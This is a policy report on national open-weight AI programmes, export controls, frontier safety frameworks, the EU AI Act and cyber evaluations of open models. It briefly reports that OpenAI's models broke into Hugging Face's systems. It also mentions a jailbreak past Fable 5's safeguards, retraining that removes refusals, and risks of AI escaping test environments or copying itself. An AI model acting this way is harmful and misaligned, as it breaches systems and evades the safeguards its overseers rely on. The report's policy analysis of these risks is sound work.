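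Developing local talent is the weakest reason to publish weights, because engineers learn to train a large model by training one. South Korea's ban on entries built from foreign weights would serve that aim even if every team kept its weights private. Publication does help people outside the team. A student can follow K2 Horizon's development through 380 saved checkpoints, whereas someone with only the final weights mainly learns how to adapt a model. But the files are just as useful to students in other countries, so this benefit is not specifically national.

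### A model of how open to be

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat openness as something a government sets, like a tax rate. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity. In their model, a planner divides a budget among four "pillars", which are data, computing power, control over models, and norms, meaning how well AI fits local languages and values. The strength of each pillar runs from 0 to 1 and rises more and more slowly with spending:

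strength = 1 − e^(−a × spending)

The parameter a measures how well a country turns money into capacity. Control over models also gets a bonus proportional to data strength multiplied by computing strength, so a country with many chips but no data gets no bonus. A weighted sum of the four strengths gives a sovereignty score, S. The planner divides the budget so that one more unit of money would raise S by the same amount wherever it was spent.

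Openness, O, runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in joint research, open models and cross-border cloud services. The planner chooses the spending and the level of openness that maximise welfare, W:

W = α × S + (1 − α) × g × ln(1 + k × O) − λ × p × O

The weight on sovereignty is α. The numbers g and k determine the benefits of openness, p is the cost of exposure to foreigners, and λ is the country's sensitivity to that risk. Because the benefits level off while the cost keeps rising at a constant rate, there is a best level, at which a little more openness would bring exactly as much benefit as cost:

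O = (1 − α) × g ÷ (λ × p) − 1 ÷ k

Suppose α is 0.5, g and p are 1, and k is 4. A country whose sensitivity to risk, λ, is 0.5 should choose an openness of 0.75. If λ doubles to 1, the best level falls to 0.25, and if it doubles again, the best level is zero. These inputs are invented, but they show how strongly the result depends on λ, which nobody can measure.

The formula also implies that a state should be less open the more it values sovereignty. Singh and Sengupta give the UAE a high weight on sovereignty, yet Abu Dhabi has produced one of the two fully open model families in the five countries. One explanation is that O combines reliance on foreign technology, which exposes a country to its suppliers, with the release of a country's own model, which the country still has afterwards. For the Gulf states, Singh and Sengupta recommend an intermediate level of openness with safeguards.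 For India, where they find control over models weaker than the other pillars, they recommend investing in data and computing power together.

The model also fits a decision to publish weights poorly because it lets a planner who regrets a level of openness lower it the following year, while no government can recall a release. In addition, the cost of exposure per unit of openness stays the same however capable the country's AI models become. Singh and Sengupta mention that the cost could instead rise faster than openness does, but for weights it would make more sense to tie it to what the released model can do.

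### Open models built on open models

In January 2026, 40 of the 50 projects in the index disclosed how they had built their models. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 started from another developer's open weights, and four did both. The 23 projects that started from open weights used 36 base models in all.

| Base model family | Owner | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
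| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper, for speech recognition | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

National programmes are open partly because a few foreign companies released open models first. Greece's Krikri, Chile's Latam-GPT and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI all started from Llama, K2 Think started from Qwen, and Sarvam-M started from a Mistral model.

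Those companies have their own reasons to publish. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Llama undercuts Meta's closed rivals without harming its advertising business, and that Nvidia wants many small builders because they all need chips. If those reasons change, the companies may publish fewer models. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's newer Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form. Chavez also saw signs that Alibaba was becoming more closed, although it promised in July to publish its largest Qwen model.

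Before 2025, only one project in the index, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Qwen, but a new project adopted it in every quarter of that year. No new project chose Mistral after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025. By mid-2026, according to CNAS, six countries, including Egypt and Kazakhstan, had national models built on Chinese models.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, compares China's free model weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies won telecoms contracts in poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The comparison is imperfect, because a downloaded model keeps working without its maker, and the user becomes dependent later, when they want the next version.

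### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

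Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable 5 had more safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of users. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration in which the method was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the government has not published its own.

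The controls had ended by 1 July. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted them without explaining them, and that they followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, attributes the controls to the models' hacking abilities.

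Lawyers treated the order as a precedent. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had applied to chips. The lawyers warned that a company might breach such an order without noticing, because its sales software or internal tools could send requests to the model automatically.

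The order gave strong evidence to governments that doubted foreign suppliers. It took effect within hours, came without public reasons and affected American customers as well as foreign ones. NCUSCR (2026), an American body concerned with relations with China, points out that the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released highly capable open models at almost the same time. No government could have switched off downloaded copies of those models.

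It is less clear that the order supports publishing national models. A private copy of a closed model would have been just as safe from suspension, and many customers could switch to Anthropic's other models for the three weeks. If Anthropic's account is right, the government was also worried that users could get past a safeguard, which is even easier with open weights. A government concerned about an open model could not suspend access to weights that people had already downloaded.

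### China's draft controls of October 2026

Many people who stopped trusting American suppliers turned to Chinese open models, and then the Chinese government began to consider restricting those too. In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models. The most restrictive option was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Yet on 17 July President Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

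The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Exporters must already register transfers of any of the 40 while the ministries work on the final rules. China had never before attached an interim requirement like this to such a draft.

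Large models fall in the licensed group. A developer would need permission to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any one of three criteria.

| Criterion | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP | None released (the largest used about 2 × 10^25) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models |
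| Among the world's top ten on a leading ranking | Unclear, as the draft names no ranking |

The ranking criterion could be the broadest, because a model could qualify on performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. Training on "important data", which Chinese law defines as information whose leak could threaten national security or public safety, can also bring a model under control. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists this as a separate ground, with an exception if such data makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes it as a condition that applies together with the size or ranking criterion, which would make the rule much narrower.

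The draft has two exceptions for open models. It does not cover weights that are already public, which gives Chinese companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. The government also promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. Colville leaves open whether that means a little paperwork or a new means of control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* also treats the draft as a sign that China's long support for open weights may be shifting.

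Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites the ministry as saying that access through websites, apps and APIs would stay outside the restrictions. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times, although a Chinese provider using its own overseas servers might get an automatic licence. This is awkward for sovereign AI, because foreigners could keep sending their data to a Chinese company's service, while access that keeps their data at home would need permission.

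The immediate effect on national programmes would be small. Most of them build on models far below 2 trillion parameters, and the DeepSeek and GLM models that Sarvam and Mistral host already have public weights. It is less certain that the next versions will. ChinaTalk expects both DeepSeek and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion parameters with their next releases, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November.

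Together, the two governments have made every way of getting a foreign model look less reliable. CNAS reports that more countries are training their own models because they fear losing access to foreign ones. If those countries publish the weights, others will have more models to build on.

### Revenue, armed forces and security

Companies close their models mainly to make more money. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies, most of which publish their best models, together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Openness may not explain the whole gap, since weaker chips and lower prices may also contribute. Mistral has faced the same pressure, and its latest licence stops other companies from selling access to Large 4 without an agreement.

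Public institutes such as TII and the Swiss universities can ignore the pressure to earn money from their models, and SK Telecom probably can too, because its main business is phone services. Sarvam cannot ignore it for long. The Indian government favours openness, but its AI mission asked applicants whether their projects could support themselves, which gives developers a reason to charge.

Military use is a different reason for secrecy, and Mistral, Sarvam and SK Telecom all do some defence work. A model trained on classified documents might repeat them, so no army would want it published. A developer can still publish its general model and adapt a private copy for the army, and an open licence makes it easy for a ministry to adapt the model itself. Oman's Moein and the Viettel pilot suggest that civilian administrations also prefer to keep some models private. China's draft would go further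 and ban the export of advanced agents for military use and core government work.

Security limits apply to the general model itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of release, with a model's openness decided by risk assessment rather than ideology or commercial pressure, and calls for investment in technical safeguards and society's preparedness. Meta has already made a decision of this kind, keeping Muse Spark's weights private after its tests found that the model, before safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological capabilities. The Chinese draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping a closed test environment or copying itself, unless the technology is already public.

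Of the five countries, only France has so far published a model that its developer concedes could make real attacks easier. Deciding whether to publish has been easier for the others because their models are weaker. That may change soon, since South Korean officials and Sarvam both want more capable models.

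## Which of these developers have published a frontier safety framework

By December 2025, two of the eleven leading developers in the five countries had published a frontier safety framework: G42 in Abu Dhabi and Naver in South Korea. Neither builds its country's main national model. Mistral, TII, Sarvam, SK Telecom and the Swiss universities build those models, and none of them was on the list of such frameworks kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Most of these developers therefore seem to lack a framework, although only Mistral and TII had promised to write one.

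### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. It lists 16 signatories, including Mistral, TII, G42 and Naver. Each promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025.

The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company had to explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations and check how close its models were to each threshold. If it could not keep a model's risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Home governments were to advise on the thresholds where appropriate. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them.

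The text does not forbid companies from publishing weights. Signatories promise to protect "unreleased" weights, which leaves them to decide when to release. But publishing weights is the most permanent way to deploy a model, so the promise not to deploy above a threshold should cover it.

The commitments apply only to "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could therefore argue that it has nothing to report. TII could easily argue this, since its largest recent Falcon model has 34 billion parameters. Mistral could too, because Large 4 trails the best closed models. But G42 and Naver were not leading the field either and still published frameworks, which weakens this argument.

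Four more companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists 12. Ten of the 12 come from the original 16 signatories. The six signatories without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, TII and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. IBM, Mistral, TII and Zhipu all publish the weights of important models. This may help explain why they have no framework, because a developer that publishes weights gives up more by promising to withhold some of them. However, Meta wrote a framework even though it had also published the weights of its main models.

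### Who has one

The table shows METR's findings for all eleven developers. A dash means that METR lists no framework to assess.

| Developer | Signed in May 2024 | Framework | Capability thresholds | Rule against release above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| TII | Yes | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| IFM | No | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| G42 | Yes | February 2025 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes, if safeguards fall short |
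| Sarvam AI | No | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| BharatGen | No | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| LG AI Research | No | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| SK Telecom | No | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| Upstage | No | Not on METR's list | – | – |
| Naver | Yes | 2024, new version July 2026 | None | In the 2024 version only |
| Swiss consortium | No | Not on METR's list | – | – |

The list covers companies more than universities, and METR may have missed a framework that exists only in Korean or French. A developer could also have published a framework during 2026.

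A developer can also test for dangerous capabilities without a framework. The Apertus team, for example, manually tested whether its model would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A framework adds an advance decision about which test results would stop a release. Mistral's Large 4 shows why the timing matters, because the company already planned to publish the weights when it opened the preview for testing.

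### G42's levels

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the summit in France. G42 (2025) presented it as part of the company's Seoul commitment. METR lists nine common elements of such frameworks, from capability thresholds to plans for updating the policy. G42's framework contains all nine, as do only five others: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's count records whether each element is present, not how strong it is. METR and the non-profit SaferAI helped G42 write the framework.

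The framework initially sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help to design new weapons that could do much more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. G42 may later add thresholds for AI that acts on its own and for advanced manipulation.

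A model's capabilities determine which deployment safeguards it needs against misuse by users and which security measures it needs against theft of its weights. There are four levels of each.

| Level | Deployment safeguards must withstand | Security must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special requirement | No special requirement |
| 2 | A determined user trying to get round the refusals | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups |
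| 3 | Sophisticated attempts at misuse | Concerted, state-backed attempts at theft |
| 4 | Concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | Concerted, state-backed attempts at theft |

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level the model needs, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level. These are firm commitments, but an outsider would struggle to tell when they apply, because words like "powerful" and "critical" are open to interpretation and the top two security levels have almost the same definition.

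G42's security levels also restrict it to publishing the weights of models with minimal hazardous capabilities. On its website, G42 says that a model at security level 1 has the potential for open-source release. From level 2 upwards, it must be highly unlikely that a malicious group could obtain the weights, a condition G42 could not meet after putting them online. Google DeepMind's framework is looser, because the company may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

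G42 has contributed to Abu Dhabi's open models mainly as a partner, so it is unclear how far its framework applies to them. G42 launched K2 Think with MBZUAI seven months after publishing the framework, but the university's institute, IFM, had trained the model. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a committee that reviews AI systems the group develops or buys, and K2 Think does not clearly fit either description. G42 has a closer connection to Jais, the Arabic model family, because people on a G42 training programme contributed 14 billion Arabic tokens to it. Under its own rules, G42 could support publishing a Jais model only at security level 1.

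If G42 applied its thresholds to K2 Horizon, it could not determine from the published test results whether the model reached them, because IFM did not test for help with biological weapons or measure how much the model could help an attacker.

G42 planned to implement the framework in three phases, with the last to begin after a year, in about February 2026. The transparency report mentions a register of every model in development and says the company will commission annual external governance audits. The review committee can halt a project in extreme cases. A published audit would be the best evidence that these bodies do what the documents describe.

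The policy may soon come under pressure. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia had formed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nvidia says that "cyber defenders need open, frontier agentic systems for self-defence" (The National, 2026). But a system good enough for that can probably help attackers too. The alliance wants developers to publish their weights, and if G42 builds such a system, its own cyber threshold might prevent it from doing so.

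### Naver replaces its framework

Naver published its first framework in 2024. Naver (2024) divided the dangers into two kinds. It defined loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as people using AI for purposes such as making biochemical weapons. For loss of control, Naver would review its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It suggested training compute as an indicator of performance, because larger systems usually perform better.

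For misuse, Naver sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. It could release a general-purpose system with little need for safeguards and monitor it afterwards, but would hold back one with a high need until it had reduced the risk. It would limit special-purpose systems to authorised users, and would not deploy those with a high need for safeguards.

METR found five of its nine elements in this document. The missing ones included capability thresholds and measures to protect weights. A rule that a system "needs safeguards" is vaguer than a description of what the system can do, so the framework depended heavily on the judgement of whoever filled in the matrix.

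Naver replaced its AI Safety Framework on 7 July 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company moved its focus from models to the services people use.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, by purpose and need for safeguards | Services, by field, breadth of use and effect on people |
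| Risks | Loss of control, and misuse such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life, economic harm and unjust discrimination |
| When it reviews | Every three months, or after a sixfold gain | Before launch for the riskiest services, and afterwards |
| Strongest listed response | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating |

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has strengths. Naver's services now combine its own models with other companies' models, and reviewing each model separately could miss problems that arise when they work together. The framework also describes a dedicated safety centre, set up in March 2026, and gives the board of directors the final decision. Naver put its AI Tab search service through the new process before launching it.

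Naver's new text is weaker than the old one as a frontier safety framework. It no longer includes loss of control as a category, and it removes the matrix cell containing the instruction not to deploy, although Naver still decides after testing whether a service meets its standards. METR credited Naver in 2025 with a condition for halting deployment, but one as clear would be hard to find in the new text.

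Naver's framework is built on services, so it also does not cover published weights. Its matrix rates systems by field of use and audience, and a model on Hugging Face has neither until someone builds a product with it. The 2024 version did imply a limit on publishing, because Naver cannot restrict a system to authorised users once anyone can download it. In another post, Naver (2024) listed open-source access to frontier capabilities as a risk because it makes indiscriminate use hard to monitor. Neither version sets a rule for when Naver may publish a model.

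### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act may oblige Mistral to do much of what it promised in Seoul. The Act's duties depend mainly on training compute. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have transparency and copyright duties for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and above 10^25 FLOP they must also keep the model safe and secure. The rules apply to any developer that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based.

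| Type of model | Main duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, free and open licence | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Sarvam 105B, A.X K1, Apertus |
| General-purpose, other licence | The same, plus technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Models whose licences restrict use |
| Systemic risk, any licence | All of the above, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Probably Mistral Large 4 |

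The developer of an open model loses its exemption from the paperwork once the model counts as a systemic risk, as the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also stated. Large 4 may not have qualified anyway, because its licence restricts companies that sell access to the model.

Mistral trained Large 4 with roughly 1.5 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate from press figures. That is above the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Mistral must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. Its advertising of the model's cyber abilities would weaken that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article. None of the other national models used as much compute.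 The larger Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Act is vague about what reducing a systemic risk means in practice. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which explains the law, describes the Code as a voluntary way to comply. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

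Signatories to the Code's safety chapter adopt a framework much like the one that companies promised in Seoul. It covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. For each, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also commits signatories to using at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

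One measure that directly affects open-weight models requires safeguards to withstand pressure, including retraining meant to remove a model's refusals, and requires the developer to take into account how it releases the model. Mistral cannot limit who retrains Large 4, so its best route to compliance would be to show that the model poses an acceptable risk even with its refusals removed. Testing a deliberately retrained copy is therefore close to essential.

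The Code is more lenient about theft. In a sample framework that METR (2025) based on it, the duty to protect unreleased weights does not apply to a model if a more capable open-weight model is available. There is little point in guarding a model when thieves could download a better one. Each strong open release therefore lowers the security required for weaker closed models, including those of other companies.

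Mistral could comply with the Code and still be missing from METR's list. Signatories give their framework to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore have a full framework that outsiders never see. That would satisfy the law but not the Seoul commitments, which called for publication.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026, two months before Mistral published Large 4. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Mistral's expected recurring revenue of $1 billion a year would be about $30 million. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but for Large 4 such an order would stop only Mistral and its licensed hosts from offering it.

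### South Korea, India, the UAE and Switzerland

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It has a category for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses in sensitive fields, which Naver built into its new framework. The Act also sets safety duties for models above a training-compute threshold, which the government sets by decree. A threshold close to the EU's would exclude SK Telecom's A.X K2, whose training compute was about a sixth of the EU's threshold.

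The Korean government has a more direct tool than the Act. It could make a published framework a condition of support in its model competition. This would take almost no extra resources, and LG's change of licence suggests that a team would comply.

Though India's AI governance guidelines are not binding, the government could write a clause on dangerous capabilities into its funding agreements. The clause would have mattered little for the first models, which were small, but it would matter more for the model Sarvam now plans for coding and cybersecurity.

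The UAE has a set of AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines, whose priorities G42 lists as fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, robustness, and safety and security. These are general aims for responsible AI use, and a developer could pursue them all without deciding what it would do if a model could help to build a weapon. G42 voluntarily goes further. For example, it sorts its systems into risk classes in line with the EU AI Act and applies strict requirements to those in sensitive fields such as health and policing.

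Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to amend existing laws where necessary. The EU AI Act therefore has the most specific rules for the Apertus team, at least where the universities offer the model in the EU. The Act's safety duties could also apply to the team if a version 2.0 used a larger training run.

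### Reasons for doing without one

A framework takes little work for a developer with weak models. At the first level of G42's framework, for example, the company needs no new safeguards. Such a developer can reasonably feel that it has nothing to write about, and the Seoul definition of frontier AI would exclude most of the national models. But a developer that waits until a model looks dangerous will be setting its threshold when it already has the results and a launch date is approaching.

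The weakness may also be temporary. *Beyond the Binary* argues that open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in a few months, while the rules for releasing them lag behind. SK Telecom's second model came out about eight months after its first and scored more than three times as high on a test of expert questions.

Scepticism about extreme risks, such as Mensch's, is another reason, but a company can be sceptical and still write a framework. Neither of G42's two thresholds involves AI escaping human control. METR notes that the frameworks of Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere emphasise more specific risks rather than only catastrophic ones, and Cohere's covers malware and discriminatory decisions. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, so it already accepts the risk that a cyber threshold would address.

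A published threshold would let people outside the government see whether a developer had kept to it. State-backed developers may feel they need no public document because they answer to the government. The Seoul commitments give home governments a role in setting thresholds and testing models, and a state body can examine things that a company would not want to publish. But each of these governments also wants its national model to succeed. In the UAE, the same person can both oversee a model and have an interest in its success, because G42's chairman is also the national security adviser.

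Open developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate over publishing a framework. Most of the usual safeguards end once the weights are public, so the only meaningful promise a company like Mistral could make is to keep a model's weights private if the model proves too dangerous. Meta has kept such a promise with Muse Spark, but it earns its money from advertising. For Mistral, keeping that promise would mean withholding its best model from customers who chose the company because nobody can take its models away.

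## How close these models come to dangerous capabilities, and what their release adds

Whether any of these developers should hold back a model's weights depends on what the model can do. The usual measure of general ability is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which currently combines nine tests into one score. Artificial Analysis often replaces the tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* shows no score for India's main model on version 5.0.1, the November 2026 edition, so the five countries can only be compared roughly, across several editions.

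### Five countries on a moving scale

Mistral's preview of Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's tests in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The same preview scores 25 on version 5.0.1 because the tests became harder. Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0.2 on 24 November.

| Country | Model | Score | Edition | Comparison from the same source |
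|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 Preview | 38 | 4.3.2, October 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (China), 46 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 5.0.1, November 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5, 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon 375B | 31 | Not stated, October 2026 | Median of large open-weight models, 18 |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | 47 | Not stated, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (United States), 63 |
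| India | Sarvam 105B | 18 | Not stated, April 2026 | gpt-oss-120b (United States), 33 |

Motif 3 appears to lead the table only because Artificial Analysis tested it on an easier version of its test. In October, Artificial Analysis called the Large 4 preview the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, so Motif 3 presumably scored below the preview's 38 on version 4.3.2. The preview trailed at least five Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 in September.

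The K2 Horizon score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. The score is probably also from version 4.3, since on version 5 it would put K2 Horizon well above Large 4.

India is further behind. In April, Artificial Analysis scored Mistral Small 4 at 27, nine points above India's Sarvam 105B. Small 4 scores only 4 on version 5.0.1 of its index, so the April version of Sarvam's model would probably score close to zero. Apertus, the Swiss model, would probably score about as low, because it did poorly in its developers' own tests.

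### What a general index leaves out

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the index into four categories of equal weight:

index = (knowledge work + coding + science + general) ÷ 4

The index has no category for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but avoiding invented facts counts for 5 per cent of it. A model could therefore gain points by inventing fewer facts without becoming more dangerous, or become much better at breaking into computers while its overall score hardly moved.

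Artificial Analysis also runs a separate Cyber Index, the average of three security tests. Large 4's preview is level with GLM-5.3-Flash on this index, though it trails on the general one. But refusals distort the measure. Of the seven models Tom's Hardware compares, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result on one of the three tests, with 37 per cent. It scored zero on another, apparently because it declined the tasks, which lowered its average to 33. If it had matched Large 4's 82 per cent on that test, it would have averaged about 61 and come first.

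On 1 December Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five tests checks whether common tricks can get past the refusals. The index is useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but a high score means little for a model with published weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away.

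### What governments have tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured one dangerous capability directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the cyber capabilities of two Chinese open-weight models with those of older closed models.

The first part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

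The second part used simulated networks. In one, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it, which was not a leader in cyber even at the time.

AISI concludes that the leading open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. However, the simulated networks had no defenders or alarms, so the tests may overstate how well the models would do against defended networks. The comparison does not show whether open models will soon match the two closed models that made unusually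 large gains in April 2026. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities, which would include biological weapons.

Britain and the United States later jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the testers used 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measured how far a model got towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

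No government appears to have published a comparable test of a model from any of the five countries. State bodies tried the Large 4 preview but have not published their findings. A South Korean agency ran safety tests for the national competition, which counted for about two points in a hundred. The safety results for K2 Horizon and Apertus come from their developers.

AISI's estimate is probably a fair rough guide to Large 4, given that model's Cyber Index score. The other national models are likely to be further behind. In April, Sarvam 105B completed 1.5 per cent of the tasks in a hard test of command-line work, against 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air, and a model that weak would be unlikely to complete a 32-step attack by itself. Outsiders can check this without the developers' permission, because they can download Large 4 or SK Telecom's A.X K2 as easily as AISI downloaded GLM-5.2, but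 attackers can download the models too.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose an attacker always picks the most capable model available. Then a new release matters only if it beats everything already public:

added capability = the larger of 0 and (new model − best public model)

MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights are already public, scores 46 on the index, so releasing a model that scores 31 adds nothing. The index is only an illustration, since the comparison should use a test of the dangerous capability itself.

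Releasing most of the national models adds little danger at present, because someone who wants help with hacking can already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Potential victims would be no safer if Sarvam or the Swiss universities had kept their weights private. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss in 2025, and published it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

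The argument is weaker where a national model is better at a particular task than its overall score suggests. Mistral's Large 4 trails several Chinese models overall but had the best result on one cyber task, so Mistral cannot rely on its overall rank. In a blind test by the Korean company Upstage, judges preferred its model to DeepSeek's in Korean conversation. A model that writes more natural Korean, Odia or Emirati Arabic could also write more convincing fraudulent messages, even if it is worse at other tasks.

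A model's price can matter as much as its ability. One run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A weak model that runs on cheap hardware can therefore add some risk, although attackers can already use small Chinese models for much of the same work.

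The argument could also stop applying if China's draft export controls led its companies to stop publishing their best models. Copies already downloaded would still work, but the best public model would stop improving. If its score stayed at 46 and Mistral then published a model that scored 50, Mistral would have given attackers something new and could no longer point to a stronger Chinese model.

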